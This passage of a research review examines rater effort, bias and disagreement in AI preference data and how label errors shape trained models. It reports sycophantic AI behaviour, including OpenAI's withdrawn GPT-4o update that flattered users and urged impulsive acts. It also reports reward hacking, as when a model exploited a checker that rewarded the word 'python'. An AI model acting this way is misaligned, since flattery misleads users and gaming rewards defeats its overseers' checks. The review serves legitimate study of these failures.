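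The psychiatrists were interviewed after they had rated the answers, so they may have made their choices sound more principled than they were. Their scores for how severe a possible harm would be and how likely it was had a correlation of 0.91, a sign that they may have taken a shortcut by forming one impression and entering it twice. This would be understandable, since each of them had 2,880 scores to give. They rated each answer only once, so it is unclear whether they would have given the same scores again.

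The form of the question also affects which items raters disagree about. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of AI answers, with two students judging each pair. The students scored each answer separately from 1 to 5 and, at another time, saw both answers and said which was better. Overall agreement was about the same in both formats, but the students mostly disagreed about different items. The overlap was 0.25, on a scale where 1 means the disputed items were identical. Chance alone would produce roughly 0.1 to 0.15.

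Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the task than on the items. Momentary slips could produce a similar result, because they would fall on different items each time. When students compared pairs directly, their choices matched the ones implied by their own separate scores 60% of the time. Two students comparing the same pair agreed 59% of the time. After correcting for chance, students agreed with themselves only slightly more than with each other. To find out how much of the students' inconsistency came from the change in format, the researchers would have needed to give some students the same format twice.

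### Length, position and borrowed answers

To save effort, a rater can judge an answer by its length or appearance. In PRISM, each extra 100 characters was associated with a 2.7-point higher score. The researchers had told the models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, so even doubling a reply from 150 to 300 characters would add only about 4 points. Refusals to help scored 9 points lower.

The raters don't seem to have rewarded neat formatting for its own sake. Line breaks went with scores 10.8 points lower, though numbered or bulleted lists scored 7.2 points higher than other replies with line breaks. A list would therefore score 3.6 points below an unbroken paragraph of the same length.

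A longer reply may tell the user more, so the link between length and score doesn't prove low effort. Kirk and colleagues didn't adjust for which model wrote the reply or how good its content was. Together, all the features they tested, including length, explained only about 6% of the variation in scores. To test more directly whether raters use length as a shortcut, an experiment could pad some answers with words that add nothing. If raters preferred the padded versions, they would be responding to length or to the sense of thoroughness it creates.

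The students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment didn't show the preference for the first option that satisficing theory predicts. They chose the first answer in 43% of comparisons and the second in 37%, but probably because the first answers were better, since the students had also given those answers higher scores when they saw each answer alone.

The time a rater takes can be a misleading measure of effort, although it is the most obvious one. An expert may spot a dangerous drug dose in seconds, and a slow rater may have taken a break. In the wheelchair-access trial, people offered a bonus took longer but were hardly more accurate. Very short times are more informative, because nobody can compare two 400-word answers in four seconds.

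Raters can save even more effort by pasting both answers into a chatbot and copying its choice, and those who do could look like excellent raters. Dsouza and Kovatchev also had language models judge their 720 pairs, and the models agreed with one another more than the students did. If raters on a project suddenly agree much more often, they may have become more careful or may all be using similar chatbots.

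On factual questions, a rater who copies a good chatbot may well make fewer mistakes, but the company is then unknowingly paying human wages for AI feedback. The company loses most on questions where it wanted a person's reaction, such as whether a reply is tactful or too flattering. PRISM discouraged participants from using language models to write their survey answers. Copying is harder to detect in ratings, because a click has no writing style to examine.

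### How to tell the causes apart

Low effort, difficult tasks, lack of an opinion and real disagreement can all produce the same conflicting scores. A few simple tests should give different results for each cause.

| Cause | Same rater sees the item again weeks later | Clear-cut items | More at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | Score often changes, unless the rater uses a steady shortcut | Some mistakes | More care and steadier scores |
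| Too difficult | Score often changes | Few mistakes | More time but little improvement |
| No opinion | Score often changes | Few mistakes | Little change, or more use of a "cannot judge" button |
| Real difference of opinion | Score stays about the same | Few mistakes | Little change |

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that repeating 5% would add only $250 to a $5,000 job. But they also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, so at 5% each person would have to rate 300 to 400 items. That is practical for full-time contractors, but not for crowdworkers who do only 30 tasks.

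Repeating items alone doesn't distinguish low effort from difficulty, and it doesn't catch consistent shortcuts. A rater who always picked the longer answer would be consistent, as would one who always asked the same chatbot, provided it gave the same verdict each time. Asking for a short reason on a random sample of ratings would help, particularly if raters had to give it immediately. Two or three such reasons would have made Rater C's rule about AI reminders obvious.

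Varying the stakes would be the most direct way to separate low effort from the other causes, but none of these studies did so. PRISM, for example, paid £9 an hour, with no bonus for careful ratings. The bonus experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* used questions with known answers, so it doesn't show whether higher stakes would make people's opinions steadier.

A company could test this without an answer key. It could recruit a larger group of psychiatrists and arrange for a clinic to use some of the answers they approve. A random half would know that answers they approved could reach patients, while the others would rate the same answers for research only. Both groups would rate some of the answers again two weeks later. If the psychiatrists with more at stake gave more consistent scores, low effort was probably part of the problem. If they were no more consistent, and people like Rater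 A and Rater C still gave 4s and 2s to the same answers, the company would have to decide which rule it wanted its model to follow.

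## Do raters favour answers that agree with them?

The three psychiatrists judged advice to invented strangers, so any flattery wasn't aimed at them. Most paid raters are in the same position, but ordinary users often ask about themselves. If someone asks a chatbot whether they were right to miss a friend's wedding, the answer is partly a judgement of them. Hired raters have less reason to enjoy a flattering answer, but they may still favour one that agrees with the user or matches their own politics.

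Researchers have studied both groups, mostly by comparing how people rate more and less agreeable answers. None of them varied what the raters stood to gain or lose by judging well.

### Being told one was right

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being a person whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in a live chat with an AI model that either took their side or didn't.

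Participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. On a scale from 1 to 7, endorsement added 0.64 and 0.90 points in the two experiments with imagined disputes and 0.46 points in the one with real conflicts. For comparison, believing that a person rather than an AI had written a reply added 0.64 points. Participants also trusted the endorsing model more and rated themselves 13% more likely to return to it.

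In a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, endorsement mattered least in people's own conflicts, where it should have mattered most if people mainly enjoyed hearing good things about themselves. The comparison is imperfect, because a long chat gives people more to judge than a single reply does, and because the researchers asked for fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing anyone. Still, people evidently prefer a reply that sides with the person in the dispute even when they are only imagining being that person, which some companies ask hired raters to do.

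The experiments had no neutral reply. When Cheng and colleagues tried one, readers often took it as quiet approval. In the live chats about real conflicts, the endorsing model sided with people about as often as leading commercial chatbots do, so that experiment compared roughly ordinary behaviour with unusually critical behaviour. It shows that people rate an AI lower when it criticises them, but not that they would rate it higher if it flattered them more than chatbots already do.

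### Less flattery than usual, and more

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one OpenAI model: an ordinary one with no special instructions, one told to put accuracy before agreement, one told to be mildly agreeable and one told to be strongly agreeable. On a test of general knowledge, all four got 53 or 54% of the answers right. The researchers then asked them other questions and had a simulated user keep pressing for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version finished with 81.9% right, the ordinary one with 59.6%, the mildly agreeable one with 44.7% and the strongly agreeable one with 8.7%.

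Next, 200 people each discussed three proposals, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. The accuracy-first version had held out best against pressure, but people rated it 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version, which had given way far more often. They also found the accuracy-first version less respectful than any of the others.

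But none of these people chose a false answer over a true one. They were discussing matters of opinion, which gave them little chance to see that the accuracy-first version was more reliable. That version may also have sounded blunter, because its instructions affected its manner as well as how readily it disagreed. Cheng and colleagues varied manner separately in one experiment and found that a warm, human-like style made no significant difference to quality ratings. This suggests that agreement matters more than friendliness, although a friendly style is not the same as tact in disagreeing.

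People may also dislike an assistant that makes them less sure of their opinions. Participants lost confidence in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 3.6% of those with the ordinary one. Losing confidence would be useful for a user who had been too sure, but it might well lower the rating.

Participants were not more satisfied with the more flattering versions. After adjusting for differences between participants, satisfaction was 0.17 points lower with the mildly agreeable version than with the ordinary one, and 0.12 points lower with the strongly agreeable version. Neither difference was statistically significant. With only about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a small gain or loss.

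A much larger experiment, reported in Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), found a small loss. Each of the 1,510 American participants did ten tasks from a set of 30, such as estimating a tax bill or dividing money between a savings account and an investment fund. In 24 of the 30 tasks, real money depended on what they or other participants decided. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and in most tasks they then discussed the decision with an AI assistant. One version of the assistant behaved like an ordinary chatbot, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. The researchers told the other version to help people feel confident in their leaning, which raised the share to 77%.

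The more flattering assistant scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness on a five-point scale and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment. People were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same assistant again, though this difference was only marginally significant. Their choice took effect for a randomly chosen 1% of them. These effects are small compared with that of replacing an older OpenAI model with a newer one, which raised usefulness by 0.18 points. People rated the flattering version as less useful even though it left them more certain of their decisions than the ordinary one did.

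Neither Conlon and Schwardmann nor Naveed and Fain compared people who had more at stake with people who had less, so their studies cannot show whether having money at stake makes people less receptive to flattery. Caplan's theory predicts that people who will lose by following bad advice have a reason to want candour, but Naveed and Fain also found no gain from extra flattery, and their participants had no money at stake. Conlon and Schwardmann may have detected a small dislike of flattery only because they had about 10,000 conversations to analyse. Their tasks, such as guessing a stranger's tax bill, also involved little self-image, and they warn that flattery may have more influence on topics tied to identity or ego.

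Participants' pay depended on their decision, not on their rating, so they lost nothing by giving a useless assistant five out of five. A chatbot user likewise loses nothing by clicking approval.

| | Cheng and colleagues | Naveed and Fain | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Personal disputes | Policy opinions | Mostly economic decisions |
| More critical than an ordinary chatbot | Rated lower | Rated lower | Not tested |
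| More flattering than an ordinary chatbot | Not tested | No significant difference | Rated slightly lower |
| Money riding on the advice | No | No | In 24 of 30 tasks |

The three studies' findings are compatible if people's approval falls when an assistant is more critical than they are used to but doesn't rise when it is more flattering. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that AI companies may have already adjusted their models to the amount of flattery users like. If so, users' ratings may not push a company to keep adding flattery, but they will fall if the company reduces it.

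### Hired raters and other people's opinions

The best-known evidence about hired raters comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 15,000 preference labels from HH-RLHF, a public dataset Anthropic collected from crowdworkers. They used GPT-4 to compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. They then estimated how much each feature changed the chance that a rater preferred an answer, holding the other features constant.

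Whether an answer matched the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of whether raters preferred it, though not always the best. The effect was modest, because no single feature changed the probability that raters preferred an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

Agreement isn't always a fault, however. A good answer agrees with a user who says that Canberra is the capital of Australia. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had an AI judge decide whether each user claim in HH-RLHF and two other datasets was valid before scoring how far each answer agreed with it. The gap in the table is the percentage of pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

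| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Crowdworkers acting as the user | Visitors to a public comparison site | Recruited raters in five countries |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| Gap, invalid moral or personal claims | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

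In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. When they differed, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Some of that preference was justified, because raters often favoured agreement with users who were right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these datasets don't support the broad claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

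The 23.4-point figure comes from people on Chatbot Arena who wrote their own prompts, made a moral or personal claim that the judge considered wrong, and then voted on the replies. Crowdworkers who were only acting as the user showed much less preference for agreement, and the recruited raters in Community Alignment showed none. This pattern is consistent with self-image playing a role, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, the models they compare and the instructions to raters, so self-image may not be the reason.

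Bhattacharjee and colleagues also sorted the claims by "stakes", meaning how consequential the claim was, not what the rater could gain or lose. On Chatbot Arena, the gap was larger for high-stakes claims (16.3 points) than for low-stakes ones (7.8 points), while in HH-RLHF it was smaller (2.9 points, compared with 12.5). The Chatbot Arena result seems to contradict the prediction that people become harder to please when a false belief could hurt them. But a visitor may raise a serious matter without planning to act on the reply, and people may most want reassurance on serious matters.

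Hired raters can also choose a sycophantic answer without any wish to please. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two replies to a user who believed one of them. One reply corrected the user and explained why, while the other agreed convincingly. The crowdworkers were not the users themselves, and they couldn't look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was more plausible.

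The researchers deliberately made the task hard. For each misconception, they generated 4,096 replies that agreed with it and used a reward model to pick the best, so the raters saw unusually persuasive falsehoods. The raters' mistakes seem to come more from ignorance than from loyalty to the user, so a bonus might not have helped much.

### Do raters vote with their party?

A hired rater may personally agree or disagree with an answer to a political prompt. In *Hope vs. Hate*, Pofcher, Homan and colleagues (2025) asked one Democrat, one Republican and one independent to label each of 3,750 YouTube comments as positive, negative, neutral or irrelevant towards LGBTQ+ people. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.477 between Democrats and independents, 0.408 between Democrats and Republicans, and 0.396 between Republicans and independents.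 Models trained on each group's labels differed in the same pattern.

Party therefore seems to matter, but even the groups that agreed most fell far short of perfect agreement. No comment had two raters from the same party, so the study can't show how often two Democrats would have disagreed. The raters also labelled other people's comments, some of them hateful, rather than choosing between AI answers.

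*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that people approve slightly more of AI answers that take their side than of balanced ones. In the study, 7,434 Americans each gave their position on four issues, such as abortion or gun control. For each issue, they then rated one AI answer to a question adapted from Reddit. Some answers argued for one side, while others gave a short paragraph to each side. On average, approval was less than 10% lower for the balanced answers than for answers that argued for the participant's own side. The two sides' approval of the balanced answers differed by less than 5%.

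People who strongly disagree about an issue can often approve the same answer. Stray and colleagues also asked participants whether each answer was fair, whether it was biased and whether it included their own view. Responses to all these questions were correlated. A company that asks raters about agreement and fairness separately, to keep one from influencing the other, may therefore get much the same response to both questions.

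The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked people to judge an answer's slant rather than say whether they approved of it. They collected 180,126 assessments from 10,007 Americans, who compared answers from 24 language models on 30 political topics without knowing which model wrote each answer. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. Stanford's business school reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning.

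Many Democrats said that these answers favoured their own side. If they had judged purely out of loyalty, they would have called the answers neutral or correct. This counts against the simple explanation that people can't see, or won't admit, a bias that suits them. It doesn't show that Democrats disliked the slant, because people can notice a slant towards their side and still prefer it. The two parties may also have agreed on the direction of the slant while disagreeing about its size.

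A company may learn more about political bias by asking raters which way an answer leans than by asking which answer they like. When Westwood and his colleagues told the models to be neutral, the answers seemed less left-leaning, especially to Republicans, and people were more satisfied with them.

Reward models can also be politically biased. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) reports that several openly available ones scored left-leaning statements higher than matching right-leaning ones. Raters' politics may have contributed, but a reward model usually starts out as a language model, which may already be biased by its training text.

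### The update OpenAI withdrew

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was an extra reward signal based on users' approval and disapproval clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It says user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers, and so probably made the problem worse. It also thinks that changes to how ChatGPT used its memory of users and more recent data may have contributed. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a version trained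 without the clicks, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the clicks contributed.

Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had tried it on a small number of users, partly by counting approval clicks and asking which of two answers they preferred, and the users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they had no test for sycophancy to back this up, and OpenAI went with the users. If clicks favour agreeable answers, counting more of them will not reveal that a model has become too agreeable.

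In its first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That might help, because a user who at first approved of bad advice may later find out that it harmed them.

The update's good results with users may still be consistent with the finding that people don't want more flattery than they already get. The update changed more than the amount of flattery, and users may have liked the other changes. Self-image also matters much more in personal advice than in a tax estimate, and OpenAI writes that it had not fully recognised how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Finally, users' clicks could help produce an extreme flatterer even if users didn't want one, because training can push a model well beyond the answers that people rated.

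### Pleasant, sincere or expressive?

A rater may approve an answer that agrees with them even though they know a critical one is better, as a way of expressing their own view (expressive responding). They may also sincerely think it is the better answer, perhaps because they reached the conclusion that suited their views (congenial inference). Or they may be honestly reporting that it was pleasant to read.

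When people judge answers about their own behaviour, most of the evidence suggests that they sincerely approve of answers that side with them. Participants in a study by Cheng and colleagues often called the model that took their side "objective", "fair" or "honest". Those who had discussed a real conflict with it became 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those the model had endorsed apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those it had criticised. Someone who privately knew that the flattering advice was poor would have had little reason to change what they wrote.

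Simple pleasure is harder to rule out for approval clicks, because users aren't told what they are supposed to approve of. Pleasure may also explain why Naveed and Fain's participants gave the accuracy-first version lower marks for satisfaction, since they were rating how they felt, but it less easily explains the lower marks for trust. Expressive answers seem most likely on political prompts, but Westwood and his colleagues found many people willing to say that an answer favoured their own party.

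An experiment could separate these explanations if the disputed point had a correct answer. Researchers could give people a problem like the bat-and-ball problem and continue with those who got it wrong. Each person would then see two AI replies of equal length and similar tone, one praising the mistaken solution and one explaining the error. Half would see replies to their own solution, and half would see replies to a stranger's solution with the same mistake. Both groups would start with the same false belief, but only people in the first would have their pride involved.

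Within each half, the researchers would ask one group which reply they preferred and another which was more accurate. They would also ask a third group about accuracy, but pay them £2 for the right choice. Using separate groups would stop people's feelings about a reply from affecting their judgement of its accuracy, as may have happened in the study by Stray and colleagues.

Suppose that, without payment, 45% of people say the praising reply is more accurate when the solution is their own, and 30% when it is a stranger's. The extra 15 points would come from self-image. If payment lowered the 45% to 30% and people took no longer to choose, they probably knew the truth already and had been giving expressive answers. If the share fell only among people who took longer, congenial inference would be more likely, because the money had led them to think again. If it stayed at 45% however long they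 took, they sincerely believed the praise. If only 30% called the praising reply more accurate whether the solution was their own or a stranger's, but many more preferred it when the solution was their own, they simply found the praise pleasant. With about 160 people in each of the six groups, the researchers would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 45% to 30%.

This design wouldn't work for a quarrel with a friend, because there is no correct answer to pay participants for. Researchers could instead tell a random half of participants that the friend would read whichever reply they approved. Those participants might then face consequences for approving an unfair verdict. But they might also approve the reply most likely to please the friend, a different bias that might be just as large.

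## What do careless and biased ratings do to the trained model?

The effect of a wrong label on the trained model depends mostly on whether other raters make the same mistake. The evidence comes from calculations and from experiments in which researchers corrupted labels on purpose, so it doesn't show how often raters with nothing at stake make such mistakes.

### Random errors and shared errors

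Suppose careful raters prefer answer A to answer B 75% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A's reward is higher than B's by ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10. Now suppose 30% of the labels come from careless raters.

If 30% of the labels come from raters who click at random, about half of those labels still go to A. If the other raters choose A 75% of the time, A gets 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 50% = 67.5% of all labels. Its lead in reward falls to about 0.73, but the reward model still ranks A first.

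Suppose careful raters prefer A 75% of the time, but 30% of the labels come from raters who always choose B because it flatters them. A then gets only 0.7 × 75% = 52.5% of the labels, and its lead in log-odds falls to about 0.10. Random clicking would have to make up 90% of the labels to reduce the lead that much. B overtakes A once more than a third of the labels are one-sided. On a closer pair, where careful raters prefer A only 55% of the time, B overtakes A when just over 9% are one-sided.

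Collecting more labels corrects only random error. The table shows the chance that most labels favour B, the worse answer.

| Labels from careless or biased raters | 9 labels | 101 labels | 1,001 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, random | 13% | Under 0.1% | Almost zero |
| 30%, all for B | 44% | 31% | 6% |
| 40%, all for B | 62% | 84% | 99.9% |

More labels bring the result closer to the split that these raters would produce in the long run. A stays ahead in that split if the careless raters click at random, but B is ahead when 40% of the labels are one-sided, so a larger sample makes the wrong result more certain. Few pairs get nine labels in practice, but a reward model pools what it learns from similar pairs, so the same thing can happen across thousands of prompts.

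### When low effort isn't random

Hurried raters who use the same shortcut also make the same errors. Suppose the 30% always choose the longer answer. When A is longer, it gets 82.5% of the labels and its reward is higher by 1.55. When A is shorter, it gets 52.5% and its reward is higher by 0.10. To fit both results, the reward model has to add about 0.83 for being the better answer and about 0.73 for being the longer one. Length is then worth nearly as much as quality, so a language model can raise the reward of any answer by making it longer.

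A habit of choosing whichever answer appears first does less harm than a habit of choosing the longer one, as long as the company shuffles the order. Shuffling makes an answer's position unrelated to its content, so the resulting errors are effectively random. Companies can't shuffle length in the same way, but they can show raters answers of similar length.

Some consistent errors are nearly harmless. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested reward models that learn from graded preferences instead of a simple choice. Systematic shifts in how raters used the scale hardly affected the models' scores on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. A rater who calls every difference "large" still puts the answers in the right order.

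### Experiments with spoiled labels

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on 160,800 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, the crowdworker dataset that Sharma and colleagues analysed. Before training, Wu swapped the preferred and rejected answers in up to half of the pairs. Random clicks are right half the time, so 30% random labels do the same damage as 15% swapped ones. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were swapped for a small model, and about 33% for a larger one.

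With 10% of labels swapped, the small model's accuracy on new pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points, so this usual test would hardly have revealed the damage. Wu then used the reward models trained on swapped labels to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and judged their choices with a reward model trained on the original labels. The more labels were swapped, the less this selection improved the answers, and at 50% it was no better than picking an answer at random. Yet the scores these models gave their own choices kept rising as they had more answers to choose from, so a company watching only those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

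It also mattered which labels were wrong. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the clearest winners left the signal largely intact, while swapping the 30% with the closest contests nearly destroyed it. Tired or hurried raters are also most likely to make mistakes on close contests. Random errors may also encourage shortcuts, such as rewarding longer answers. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped, perhaps because length was still somewhat predictive after the evidence about quality had weakened.

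In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, reward models scored 0.804 on RewardBench when 25% of the labels were random, 0.757 at 50%, 0.722 at 75% and 0.532 at 100%. Guessing would score 0.5. Even a small share of informative labels is evidently enough to raise a reward model well above guessing if the errors in the other labels are random.

These experiments provide little evidence about one-sided errors. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) calls random swapping the standard way to imitate unreliable raters. A training method that passes this test may still fail when raters share a loyalty or take the same shortcut. *ABC-Align* (2026) comes closer to testing one-sided errors with a simulation in which some labels come from an artificial teacher whose preferences lean in one fixed direction by an adjustable amount.

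Nobody knows how much error of each kind real labels contain. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of HH-RLHF labels are unreliable. When Wu asked 50 people to judge pairs from the same dataset, they agreed with the existing labels 56% of the time. Random clicking could explain this figure, because two people who each pick the better answer 67.5% of the time, as in the example with random clicking, would agree 56% of the time. Differences in taste could also explain it.

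Error rates above 50% are more informative because random clicking can't explain them. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared people's preferences with a programmed measure of success on two tasks in which a simulated robot hand handles a pen. The preferences contradicted the measure in 60% of pairs on one task and 55% on the other. These people may have shared an idea of good movement that differed from the programmers'.

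### How training enlarges a small lean

Training the language model against the reward model can turn a narrow split among raters into near-unanimity. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of giving B rather than A by:

exp(B's lead / τ)

Here τ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often, and 40% of the labels are one-sided, so that B gets 55% of all labels and leads by 0.20. With τ = 1, the trained model gives B 55% of the time, the same share as in the labels. It gives B 88% of the time with τ = 0.1 and 98% of the time with τ = 0.05.

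Correct leads grow in the same way. If 30% of labels are random, A's lead of 0.73 still makes the trained model give A more than 99.9% of the time at τ = 0.1. So random error often does little harm to the trained model, as long as the company has enough labels to rank the responses correctly.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a more general version of this result. Training makes a model agree with users' false beliefs more often if agreeing answers are overrepresented among those that the reward model scores highly. The strength of raters' preferences matters too, so they can prefer agreement in most comparisons without causing this effect. For example, suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where it endorses a blatant falsehood. Corrections are still ahead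 on average.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user hinted at a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsing replies a higher average score on 30 to 40% of questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, the chosen reply agreed with the user more often on questions where the endorsing replies had scored higher, and less often on the others.

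This is good evidence that selecting for reward enlarges an existing lean. It doesn't show that raters caused the lean, because the experiment changed the prompts, not the labels. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because the rater then shares the user's misconception. Consistent with this, Chatbot Arena visitors who made mistaken moral or personal claims strongly preferred answers that agreed with them.

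Automatic checkers provide a more extreme example. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in the programs and AI judges that score answers during training. In one study, reversing the rewards for 40% of questions lowered a model's score on a mathematics test only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another, a checker wrongly rewarded answers that contained the word "python", and the share of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Consistent errors that the model could not trigger did much less damage, as did a trigger that worked only half the time.

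A reward model fitted to human raters' past choices can keep rewarding a habit long after the raters would have tired of it. For example, it could keep giving high scores to answers just because they contain "python", which no human rater would do.

### Raters who change during a session

A rater's judgement may also change over a working day. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters who spend hours on distressing material may come to prefer replies that offer immediate, unconditional comfort. They present this as a hypothesis, with no real or simulated data, and the numbers in their calculations are illustrative. Their planned pilot study would measure the emotional style of three versions of a public AI model but would not observe any raters.

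In one of the paper's examples, 20% of labels come from strained raters, and the strain makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply. A pair that would have split 50–50 then splits 53–47, a lead of 0.12 in log-odds. At τ = 0.1, this small lead would make the trained model choose the comforting reply 77% of the time.

Raters who share a vendor, a schedule and upsetting prompts may also develop the same biases over time. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their labels contain only as much information as those of about 48 independent raters. The company may not notice the shared bias, because it often tests a reward model on labels set aside from the same raters' work. If those labels have the same bias as the training labels, a biased reward model will pass the test.

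*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) examined how people's accuracy changes over a session, though they were labelling images, not rating AI answers. Of 2,571 crowdworkers who each labelled 200 small images, 18 (under 1%) saw their accuracy fall by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves, and 9 of those 18 had passed the attention checks. However, labelling simple images is easier than judging legal advice. The paper also tested a system that relies less on a person after recent mistakes, but only with simulated people.

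*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 at the start to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth or seventh batch, and the trend was clear for two of the three. The effect of such fatigue on a reward model would depend on the habit raters fall into. Repeatedly pressing the same button adds random error if the pairs are shuffled, but if raters start judging by length, they add an error they have in common.

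### Which raters should count?

Companies can try to reduce the damage with statistics instead of better ratings. The available methods differ in which errors they can find.

| Method | Can find | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Weight raters by agreement with others | Random clicking | Errors that most raters share |
| Trust, ignore or reverse each rater | Random clicking and consistent reversal | Errors that most raters share |
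| Drop raters who contradict themselves on repeated items | Random clicking and some drift | Any consistent error, including a preference for length |
| Model groups separately | Differences between the groups | Errors common to all groups |
| Penalise a known fault, such as false agreement | That fault, even if every rater shares it | Faults nobody has thought of |

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates raters' reliability from pairs of answers that several people have rated. The method estimates which answer in each pair is better, checks how often each rater agrees with those estimates, gives more weight to raters who agree more often, and repeats these steps until the estimates settle. Training then gives less weight to pairs on which reliable raters disagree, though an evenly split pair still keeps half the maximum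 weight.

Software that scores raters by how often their labels match its estimates of the better answer should identify someone who clicks at random, because their labels will match no more often than chance would predict. It fails when most raters share an error. If six out of ten raters choose the flattering answer, the software will probably treat that answer as better and mark the four accurate raters as unreliable. A single reliability score can also hide a bias limited to one subject, such as immigration.

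*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives each rater a reliability number, like the β in some versions of the Bradley-Terry formula, but allows it to be negative. A rater who consistently prefers the worse option gets a negative number, so the software treats their vote for B as a vote for A. The method doesn't need several people to rate the same pair. In simulations where most raters were reliable, it worked out which way round the rewards should go about 99% of the time. Without a reliable majority, it can settle on the exact opposite rewards and reverse the good raters' votes. Hosseini and colleagues tested it on simulated control tasks, not on language models.

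Both methods can treat a minority's real preference as rating error. The 75% in the first example might have come from raters who each prefer A three times out of four. It might also have come from two groups, with three-quarters of raters always preferring A and one-quarter always preferring B, perhaps because A makes a joke about their religion. The Bradley-Terry formula gives A a lead of 1.10 in both cases. A filter that drops people who usually disagree with the majority would remove the second group, and every remaining label would favour A. A method that reverses such raters' labels could count the second group's votes for B as votes for A.

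Removing raters who contradict themselves is safer for people in the minority. Someone who objects to the joke today will probably object again in two weeks, while someone clicking at random may not. Ghafouri and colleagues want companies to check that ratings reflect real preferences before combining them. Their filter changed the majority verdict on up to 18.6% of requests, but it may also have dropped careful readers, so checking raters' consistency on exact repeats would be safer.

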